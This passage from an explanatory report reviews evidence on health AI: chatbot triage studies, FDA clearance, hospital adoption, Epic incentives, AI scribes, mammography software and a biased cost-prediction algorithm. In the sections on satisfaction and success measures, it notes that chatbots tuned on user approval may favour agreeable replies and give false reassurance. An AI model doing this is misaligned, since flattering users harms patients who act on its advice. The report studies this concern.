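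The chatbot was supposed to show a crisis helpline banner to users at high risk of suicide. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said the banners were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the paper's counts better support the criticism that they rarely appeared at either level of risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to people who had identified a method of suicide, the group in greatest danger, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to people who had not. For one patient, it appeared all 16 times when the message left out test results and never when the message included them.

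### OpenAI's reply and a test of newer models

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations do not usually unfold that way. The researchers did instruct the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. They argue that a chatbot that fails with clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete information patients provide.

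In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments. They gave the 60 cases to six models from early 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

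| Message | Answer as a single letter | Answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

All of the "missed" emergencies behind the 50% received advice to see a doctor the same day, so the figure replicates the Mount Sinai result less clearly than it appears to. Many answers added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. Two language models then converted each answer into a letter, and they scored this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed 23 answers from across the experiment rated 20 of them as safe.

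So the answer format strongly affects the score, and OpenAI was right that a one-letter test is a poor model of a conversation. But the format may not explain ChatGPT Health's mistakes. With the original prompt, the six newer models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in all 12 attempts when the message included test results. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 attempts. The newer models were tested on just one version of that patient, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged that version too. The product may have been running on a weaker model.

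Conditional advice could also be harder to follow than a single instruction. About 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know. In one example from *CARE-Bench*, a reply about dizziness combined self-care tips, a warning about when to seek urgent help and a request for more information. A doctor would find this plan sensible, but some people in the Oxford trial would probably have struggled to work out what to do first.

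Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 under-triaged emergencies in a test on 112 written cases. The chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all 23.

Comparable results for models released in late 2026 do not yet seem to be available. Newer models will probably score better on written cases, but giving a model the full case cannot show whether its users make better decisions.

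### Studies that followed real patients

Two recent studies by Google researchers compared a chatbot's suggestions with the diagnoses that real patients received. In the larger one, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users discussed their symptoms with one of five randomly assigned chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. One chatbot, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four were instructed to interview the user before suggesting diagnoses.

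Both kinds of interview were significantly more accurate than the conversations that users led. The chatbot's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for about 78% of users who answered standard medical questions and 72% of those whose chatbot chose its own questions. This fits the Oxford finding that people leave out important details. Most consumer chatbots let the user lead, so having them ask the questions may be a fairly simple improvement.

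The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who could not examine the patients or ask their own questions.

Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis, either at the start or two weeks later. They were similar to the other participants in age, gender and type of illness. But someone who stayed at home because a chatbot wrongly reassured them would have had no diagnosis to report, so the study would have missed the errors that matter most for triage.

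The other study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic before their urgent appointments. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases.

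The study is good evidence that AMIE can take a useful medical history, but it did not test triage. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and all the patients had an appointment. The study had no control group, and the doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses, which may have increased the agreement.

*Health and Economic Impacts of AI Symptom Checkers* (Deamant, 2025) found only nine studies of how older symptom checkers affected real users. In one, 32% of people who used the Buoy app at home said they planned to seek less intensive care than before. That could benefit patients and insurers, but only if those people did not need the care they planned to forgo, and a survey of their intentions can't establish that.

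In a study at a German emergency department, the symptom checker Ada rated 43% of patients as non-emergencies. Doctors identified 20 patients for whom its advice might not have been urgent enough, and 15 of them turned out to need emergency care. Those 15 were safe because they were already in the hospital, but the same advice might have kept them at home if they had used Ada there.

Deamant also describes a 63-year-old man who had vision problems after surgery and consulted ChatGPT, which gave him non-emergency advice. He waited 24 hours before calling an ambulance, and doctors suspected a mini-stroke. This is a single case, like that of the woman in Indonesia whose sight ChatGPT may have helped to save.

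### Completed assessments and satisfied users

Most of the figures companies report about these tools are much easier to collect than diagnoses. Babylon, which offered remote consultations as well as its symptom checker, grew quickly by these measures. Wallace and colleagues report that an NHS triage service backed by Babylon had more than 15,500 downloads and 9,700 completed triages in 2017. By 2021, the company reportedly covered 4.3 million people worldwide and had carried out 1.2 million digital consultations.

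None of those figures measures whether the advice was right. Critics alleged that Babylon's app had mistaken heart attacks for panic attacks and had suggested that a breast lump might not be cancer. Those reports don't establish an error rate, because critics pick out failures. In a 2020 test of eight apps on written cases, including Babylon's, average triage accuracy was 90% and the lowest score was 80%. Those results are respectable, but they don't show how Babylon's millions of users fared. Despite its growth, the company collapsed in 2023.

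Use can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. The NHS's online triage service, 111 online, had 2 million contacts in 2019 and 7.5 million visits in the first ten months of 2020. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) attributes the increase mainly to COVID-19.

Users can be satisfied with a tool that changes nothing. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned patients with less urgent problems at three emergency care sites in Berlin to use Ada before seeing a doctor or to receive usual care, between April 2022 and January 2023. Of the patients who used Ada, 40% said it had improved their interaction with the doctor and 2% said it had made the interaction worse.

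However, patients who had used Ada rated their interaction with the doctor at 78.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80.8 for those who received usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anxiety did not differ significantly either, so the app did not seem to cause the worry that some doctors fear. The trial did not examine whether Ada's triage advice was right, because everyone had already come for care.

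Two newer studies also found that users liked the tools. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 84% of survey respondents rated a chatbot very helpful, but patients with and without access to it were about equally likely to attend their appointments. Reassuringly, the chatbot did not put people off seeing a doctor, but equal attendance does not show that the right people went. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), more people felt prepared for a medical visit after using Google's specially designed chatbots than after using a basic one. Participants answered that survey right after the conversation, before they could know whether it had helped.

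User satisfaction is a particularly weak measure of triage quality because people usually prefer good news. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a user, they may give it five stars before they discover the mistake, so a company that tunes its chatbot for approval could make false reassurance more common.

### Weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary visits

Accuracy figures count every mistake equally, although some are far more serious than others. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that in triage one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. How many depends on how serious each kind of error is. In an invented example, two tools each advise 1,000 people, 10 of whom have an emergency and 990 of whom could safely stay at home.

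| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 3 | 1 |
| People sent for care they don't need | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 89.7% | 59.9% |

Tool B catches two more emergencies but leads to 300 more unnecessary visits, or 150 for each additional emergency caught. If missing an emergency is more than 150 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, Tool B is better, despite being much less accurate.

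The same reasoning gives a rule for an individual user. A tool should advise emergency care when the probability of an emergency is higher than:

cost of an unnecessary visit ÷ (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for recommending emergency care is about 1%. The person with the headache initially had a 0.2% chance of bleeding, which was below the threshold, but the chance rose well above it after they said that the pain had peaked within a minute. A good question can therefore prevent both missed emergencies and false alarms, whereas making a tool more cautious prevents missed emergencies only by causing more false alarms.

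Unnecessary visits take up patients' time, sometimes cost them a lot of money, and lengthen the wait for people who need urgent treatment. The people who pay for a tool may weigh these visits against missed illnesses differently from its users. An insurer saves money whenever someone stays at home, at least until a missed illness becomes more expensive to treat.

Studies have found that these tools differ considerably in how often they over-triage and under-triage patients. According to Deamant, expert panels judged that Ada over-triaged between a quarter and a half of emergency department patients and under-triaged 9% to 14%. When researchers entered such patients' answers into ChatGPT, the older GPT-3.5 over-triaged none of them but under-triaged 41%, while GPT-4 over-triaged 3% and under-triaged 22%. A comparison based only on unnecessary visits would therefore favor GPT-3.5, despite its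 having the highest rate of under-triage.

### People who cannot easily see a doctor

Doctors who recommend chatbots often compare them with no advice at all. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California San Francisco, told NPR that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than that of "your second cousin". That is the relevant comparison for someone who cannot afford an appointment, and a tool that is worse than a doctor could still help them a lot.

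The trials with lay users did not directly test whether chatbots are better than search engines. In the Oxford trial, people who used a chatbot did not make better choices than the control group, who could search the internet. This is evidence against a large advantage, at least for 2024 models and the fairly common conditions in the scenarios. It doesn't rule out a benefit for people who find written health information hard to search or understand, or who have an unusual illness.

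The benefit may also depend on what kind of help people ask for. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor and one of the AMIE researchers, advises against using AI to triage emergencies but encourages patients to use it before or after an appointment. People without a doctor have no appointment to use it for, and they are the most likely to need a chatbot for triage.

Health systems in low- and middle-income countries increasingly offer chatbots through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes three such systems, most of whose users do not speak English as a first language and have limited medical knowledge. An emergency can come up during a routine conversation about diet. Some users can't afford the care the chatbot recommends or can't get to it, so even correct advice to go to hospital may not help them. A chatbot for these users also needs to take into account which care they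 can afford and reach. Results from UK volunteers or American Fitbit owners may not apply to them.

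## Why are health AI tools bought without evidence that patients benefit?

A company can usually sell health AI in the United States without showing that patients do better with it. Hospitals often check whether a tool is accurate, but few treat enough patients to find out whether it improves health. They may also buy one for other reasons, such as saving doctors' time or raising revenue.

### What US clearance asks for

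Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. For example, a company with software that marks suspicious spots on lung scans might run it on several hundred stored scans and show that it finds about as many as an older product does. The company does not have to show that patients live longer when doctors use the software.

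The older product may have reached the market in the same way. If each new product found a share of tumours 2 percentage points lower than its predicate did, and that was close enough to pass as equivalent, the fifth successor would be 10 points below the original. This is close to a worst case, since companies normally try to improve on their predicates. But if nobody tested whether the original helped patients, showing that later products resemble it does not establish that they help patients either.

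Two other pathways require more evidence. De Novo review is for new kinds of device that have no predicate, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. AI companies rarely use either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Of these, 668 (97%) came through the 510(k) pathway, and makers reported a randomised trial for only six. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, makers reported no clinical testing for about 23% of AI devices in that specialty and relied on similarity to a predicate, while for 69% they reported an analysis of existing patient data.

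For some products this is reasonable. If new software sharpens MRI scans in much the same way as software that radiologists have used for years, a trial that measures deaths would add little. But a hospital is wrong to take clearance as proof that patients benefit.

Some software does not go through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision support tools if, among other conditions, they do not analyse medical images and clinicians can check the reasons for each recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that software warning of an urgent condition such as sepsis would not qualify for this exemption. By then hospitals had been using version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model for about four years without FDA clearance. The FDA also generally does not review software that only drafts notes or prepares bills.

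### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tried to count how many AI devices have had a proper clinical test. It searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
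| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted results in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes the 34 trials as prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but its breakdown classes four of them as retrospective. The main measure in 28 of the trials was accuracy or a surrogate outcome. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

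The search could easily have missed some trials. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, which describe the evidence available when a device was cleared and so would not mention a trial that a hospital began two years later. They also searched the medical literature by device name, but a paper may use a different name for the product. Companies' unpublished studies are also missing. The researchers classified each trial by its main outcome, so a trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary outcome would not count as one of the three.

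The exact figure of three is unreliable, but outcome testing would still be rare even if the search had missed nine out of every ten devices with such a trial. The true number would then be 30, or about 2% of the total.

The count can also make the evidence look better than it is. A device counts as evaluated on patient outcomes whatever its trial found, so some of the three may not have helped anyone. The 1,357 also exclude software that never went through FDA review.

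Without a similar count for other medical devices, it is also unclear whether AI is unusual. Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast AI devices with drugs, which need clinical trials before approval. Drugs do differ in this way, but the FDA approves many of them on surrogate outcomes, and those trials would also lack patient outcomes by this count's criteria.

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the shortage of trials largely on incentives. Investors value young companies more for regulatory milestones than for evidence of benefit, and insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has tested how they affect patient outcomes. A large trial is slow, and the company may have replaced the software by the time the trial ends. A trial is also risky, because a company that finds no benefit has paid for evidence against its own product, while competitors can keep selling products they haven't tested.

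### What happened when primary care clinicians used AI

In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) searched for primary care studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used AI advice while treating actual patients. They found ten, six of which were randomised trials.

| What the AI was for | Main results, with AI and without | Kind of measure |
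|---|---|---|
| Finding weak hearts from electrocardiograms | New diagnoses: 2.1% and 1.6% | Diagnosis |
| Finding dementia from medical records | New diagnoses: 10.3% and 12.4%, not a clear difference | Diagnosis |
| Prompting doctors to offer HIV prevention drugs | Patients starting this care: 6% and 4.5%, not a clear difference | Process |
| Preventing falls caused by medication | Better shared decisions, but no clear effect on drug changes | Process |
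| Managing childhood asthma | Children with flare-ups: 12% and 15%, not a clear difference | Patient outcome |
| Treating muscle and joint pain | Patients who felt better overall: 55.4% and 54.8%, not a clear difference | Patient outcome |

The electrocardiogram tool led to about 5 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Doctors can treat a weak heart, so some of the newly diagnosed patients may well have benefited, but the trial's result does not show that they did.

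Neither trial of patient outcomes showed a benefit, but that doesn't prove there was none. The asthma trial had 184 children, and would have needed about 2,000 in each group to reliably detect a fall in flare-ups from 15% to 12%. In the pain trial, 59.7% of patients in the AI group had an important improvement in function, compared with 70.3% under usual care. This is worrying, but the difference was smaller than the 15% that the researchers had set as clinically important. Physiotherapists also often didn't use the tool as intended, so its advice may not have caused the difference.

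A second review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from 11 studies. AI improved workflow fairly consistently in structured tasks such as screening and referral, but its effects on patients were limited and inconsistent. Only two of the studies had safety measures planned in advance. Three of the randomised trials appear in both reviews. Naye and colleagues rated all three at high risk of bias, whereas Jain and colleagues had only "some concerns" about them. A buyer who read only the Jain review might therefore trust those trials more than a buyer who read only the Naye review.

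The searches for both reviews ended before a large trial from Kenya was published in June 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to use their record system with or without advice from a large language model. The advice appeared automatically as the officers wrote their notes and cost about 4 US cents per patient.

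The notes were clearly better with the model, and expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in them. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

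One possible reason is that the model's advice changed clinicians' notes more than the care they gave. With the model, antibiotic prescribing for the conditions studied was no more accurate, and clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure no more often. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model gave its most serious warnings. They judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 195 cases. Another possible reason is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. The trial team estimated that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays. Few companies and almost no individual clinics could run a study that large.

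### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients?

Hospitals can at least check a tool's accuracy locally, and most say they do. ONC, the US federal health technology office, surveys hospitals about predictive AI, which estimates risks such as sepsis or readmission. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the 2024 survey asked specifically about testing on data from the hospital or its health system.

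| Hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 | Tested at least some models | Tested all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| For bias | 74% | 57% |

Fifteen percent of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy was up from 63% a year earlier.

Reports of the 2023 survey often sound more alarming. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those figures closely match ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so many of the remaining 39% probably tested a few for accuracy.

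These figures don't measure how good the tests were. A hospital that calculates an AUROC once can give the same answer as Mass General Brigham, which ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently at nine hospitals. MedCity News' *How Mass General Brigham Decides Which AI Tools Are Worth Scaling* reports that Mass General Brigham also monitors how tools perform in practice before extending them to more sites.

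A smaller 2026 survey by the health system UPMC and the research firm KLAS found that evaluation methods vary widely. Of the 25 health system executives surveyed, 92% said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely*. Some run formal test cases with the vendor, while others conduct limited pilots. Only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026). The other 56% may still test tools, since a hospital can test a model without a dedicated platform. With only 25 respondents, one executive's answer changes a result by 4 percentage points.

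Richer hospitals test AI tools more. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, an Association of Health Care Journalists article on the 2023 analysis, lists the researchers' suggested reasons why others might not, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required. The hospitals least able to test a model may also have patients who differ most from those in its training data, because developers often build models at large, well-funded centres.

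At most hospitals, even a careful local test can measure only a tool's accuracy. Detecting a realistic effect of sepsis alerts on deaths can take tens of thousands of patients, and a single hospital may treat only a few hundred people with sepsis a year. A hospital could join a trial with many others, but it would bear part of the cost while every hospital in the country gained from the result. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for others to run the trial.

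In September 2026, chief medical, nursing and medical information officers at major health systems said that investment in AI was outpacing strategic discipline (Dyrda, 2026, *Health systems invest billions in AI*). Two days later, *5 self-inflicted AI wounds health systems make* (Dyrda, 2026) reported that clinical leaders saw recurring failures of strategy that put patient safety and financial returns at risk. Executives had been divided about the technology itself a year earlier, when 38% of those in one survey agreed that AI algorithms were robust enough to rely on and 36% disagreed (American Hospital Association, 2025, *How Do Health Executives View AI?*).

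Some hospital technology leaders refuse certain uses of AI (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*), but a hospital's reasons for choosing a tool may have little to do with patient outcomes. Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer, Rohit Chandra, told Becker's Hospital Review that it prioritises AI with the potential for measurable returns on investment (*Health systems urge realism as AI hype meets the C-suite*). This is sensible on a limited budget, but it favours tools that save staff time or raise income over tools that prevent an illness years later.

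### The advantage of already being in the record

A hospital can switch on its record vendor's AI much more easily than it can install a competitor's. The vendor's model already has access to patients' data, and its score appears on a screen doctors have open anyway. An outside company usually needs a new contract, a security review and a connection to the record system before anyone can test its product. If the built-in tool is also free, as Epic says its sepsis model is, the outside tool has to be good enough to justify its price and the extra work.

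Adoption figures fit this explanation. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their record vendor, according to ONC. Ninety percent of hospitals with the market-leading record system used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Those using Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt either generative or predictive AI, after adjusting for size, profit margin and other characteristics. Hospitals that buy Epic tend to be larger and richer, which could explain part of the gap before adjustment. Hospitals that used any AI from their record vendor put AI to about 2.5 more uses, out of a possible 16, than hospitals that did not.

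Convenience matters less when a tool doesn't depend on the health record. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside companies and 61% had tools from their record vendor. Among hospitals using AI to read medical images, 73% relied entirely on sources other than their record vendor.

These surveys measure adoption and don't show whether patients benefit. A built-in tool could be better for patients if staff use it more reliably than a slightly more accurate tool on a separate screen. But the popularity of built-in tools is poor evidence of their quality, since hospitals would probably choose them even if separate tools were equally good.

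### Epic's Honor Roll payments

Epic has also paid hospitals that adopt predictive AI. It launched its Honor Roll in 2017 to reward customers for using its recommended practices and newer features. A July 2021 STAT investigation found that health systems could receive up to $1 million for steps that included adopting Epic's algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told STAT that Epic would boast about adoption rates when it was "essentially paying for adoptions".

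Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and did not require hospitals to use Epic's sepsis model. Hospitals had to have a model to predict sepsis early, but they could use another company's or build their own. Epic also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale with its model.

This partly answers Cohen's criticism, because a hospital with a good model from elsewhere could keep it. But a hospital without one could meet the requirement most easily by switching on the free model in its Epic software. Having a model was also enough to meet the requirement, whether or not fewer patients died. Independent tests later showed that version 1 often missed sepsis.

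The payments continued in 2025, when NYC Health + Hospitals received $748,000, TidalHealth $261,000 and SUNY Upstate Medical University $185,000 (Becker's Hospital Review, *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll*, 2025). In 2026, FMOL Health received $755,000 and Temple Health $418,000 (Becker's Hospital Review, *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*, 2026).

It is unclear whether adopting AI still counts towards these grants. The eight published categories for both years include data and analytics, population health and "staying current", but none is specifically for AI or sepsis prediction. Some AI tools may well count, because the programme rewards hospitals for adopting Epic's latest features and many of those now use AI. But the categories are too broad to confirm this, so it would be wrong to describe the recent grants as payments for AI.

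The grants are also small compared with a hospital system's budget. NYC Health + Hospitals spends more than $10 billion a year, and its grant was less than 0.01% of that. The money could still influence which features an IT department switches on first, but it can't explain why most US hospitals use AI.

Epic's separate Gold Stars programme carries no grant. It scores health systems on how many relevant Epic features they have set up and how thoroughly staff use them, so it measures adoption and engagement. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers in August 2026 that organisations with more stars tend to do better financially, but she acknowledged that Epic could not say the stars were the cause. Financial strength may well come before the stars, since Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to adopt AI.

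### AI note-taking: time, revenue and patients

The most common use of AI in US hospitals is note-taking, which few people would expect to save lives directly. An AI note-taker, or ambient scribe, records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, and a language model drafts the visit note for the clinician to correct and sign. In 2025, 73% of hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey used one. *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025* (Pennic, 2025) describes a KLAS report in which health systems strongly favoured these tools and billing software over experimental clinical applications.

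Randomised trials suggest that AI scribes help clinicians modestly. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to their usual note-writing. One scribe reduced the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about three out of ten visits, so regular users may have saved more time.

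If a doctor spends five minutes on each of 20 notes a day, a 10% time saving is 10 minutes a day. David Whitling, chief medical information officer at Boulder Community Health, told Becker's Hospital Review (*AI ROI slower than promised, leaders say*) that his organization's data also showed only a modest saving, probably because clinicians use the time for other patient care. He said hospitals that expected to fit in many more appointments have likely been disappointed.

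Scribes may improve clinicians' wellbeing more than you would expect from the minutes saved, since writing a note from memory late in the evening is tiring. Burnout scores improved modestly with both products in the Los Angeles trial. In a 2025 trial of 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues also found that a scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement from work. The clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers, but two randomised trials with similar results are better evidence than most health AI has.

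A scribe can also raise a hospital's income. US insurers pay more for a visit that involves more complex decisions, and the note has to justify the higher charge. In an invented example, an insurer pays $90 for a simpler visit and $130 for a more complex one. A doctor sees 3,000 patients a year, and more detailed notes move 150 of those visits into the higher category:

150 × ($130 − $90) = $6,000 a year

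If the scribe costs $3,000 and the insurer pays an additional $6,000, the hospital gains $3,000 without treating anyone differently. The insurer may raise premiums to cover the additional $6,000.

Whether this is a problem depends on what happened in those 150 visits. Doctors short of time sometimes leave work out of their notes and charge too little for it, so a complete note can correct an underpayment. But a scribe could also produce the same bill by listing every minor problem the patient mentioned and making a simple visit look complex. The risk is probably greater when software also chooses the charge, and 45% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the patient's chart.

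Early evidence suggests that AI scribes modestly raise revenue. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren et al., 2026) found that billed work rose by about 6% after doctors at the University of California San Francisco adopted a scribe, worth roughly $3,000 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. The doctors also had about 0.8 more visits a week, so part of the increase came from providing more care rather than charging more per visit. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use the scribe, and those who adopted it may have been trying to increase their workload anyway.

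| Who might gain | What studies have measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Less burnout and, with some products, less time on notes | Randomised trials, with self-reported burnout |
| Hospitals | More billed work per doctor | Comparison without random assignment |
| Patients | Whether they become healthier | These studies were not designed to show this |

An AI scribe could help patients if their doctors look at them instead of a screen, or if less exhausted doctors make fewer mistakes or stay in the job. It could harm them if it records a wrong dose and the doctor doesn't notice. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The Kenyan trial is a reason not to assume that better notes lead to better health, although its AI gave medical advice, which scribes normally do not.

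A hospital can reasonably buy an AI scribe to make its doctors' work more bearable. But the 73% adoption rate shows that hospitals will quickly adopt AI that helps their staff and may help their finances, before anyone has established how it affects patients.

### Computer-aided mammography

US medicine adopted computer-aided detection on a large scale before researchers knew how well it worked in practice. This software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998 through premarket approval, the stricter pathway, but that review did not guarantee that the software would help in ordinary clinics.

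In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying extra for mammograms read with computer-aided detection software. By 2008, radiologists were using the software for about three-quarters of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. A clinic that bought it could charge more for every woman it screened, whether or not the software found additional cancers.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) was the first large study of the software in ordinary clinics. It covered about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who correctly received a normal result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the share of cancers that radiologists found did not clearly increase.

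A larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015), compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. By then radiologists had had time to learn the software, and the study used digital images instead of film. Supporters could argue that the software would work better under both conditions.

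| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer given a normal result | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The software did not improve accuracy on any of these measures. The women were not randomly assigned, so clinics with the software might have had less skilled radiologists. But radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without also found a smaller share of cancers when they used it, perhaps because they paid less attention to areas it had not marked. By then the software was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

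Newer AI for mammograms seems to be much better than the older software. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read than with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were no more common with AI. These results are closer to patient outcomes than accuracy on stored images is, although the trial has not shown that fewer women die. US clinics bought the older software for more than a decade without a trial of this kind, because Medicare paid them for using it.

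## How do success measures change what the AI itself does?

Medicare's payments influenced which mammography software clinics bought. Success measures can also influence how an AI product behaves, because developers use them to decide what a model learns and which version people get. This can happen in four ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Route | How the measure affects behaviour | Strength of the evidence |
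|---|---|---|
| Training label | Developers train a model to predict the measure | Strong: researchers changed the label, and the model picked different patients |
| Reward in tuning | Training makes replies that score well on the measure more common | Good evidence that user ratings favour agreeable replies, but little on harm to patients |
| Choice among versions | A company tries several versions on users and releases the one that does best | One well-documented case, in which nobody measured health |
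| Choice among products | Products that do well on the measure gain users, and competitors copy them | Mostly indirect |

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to choose patients. Such tools score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

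*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. This was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money and insurance claims record costs in detail. The algorithm also looked fair, because it did not use race as an input and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

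But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients with the same scores also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar.

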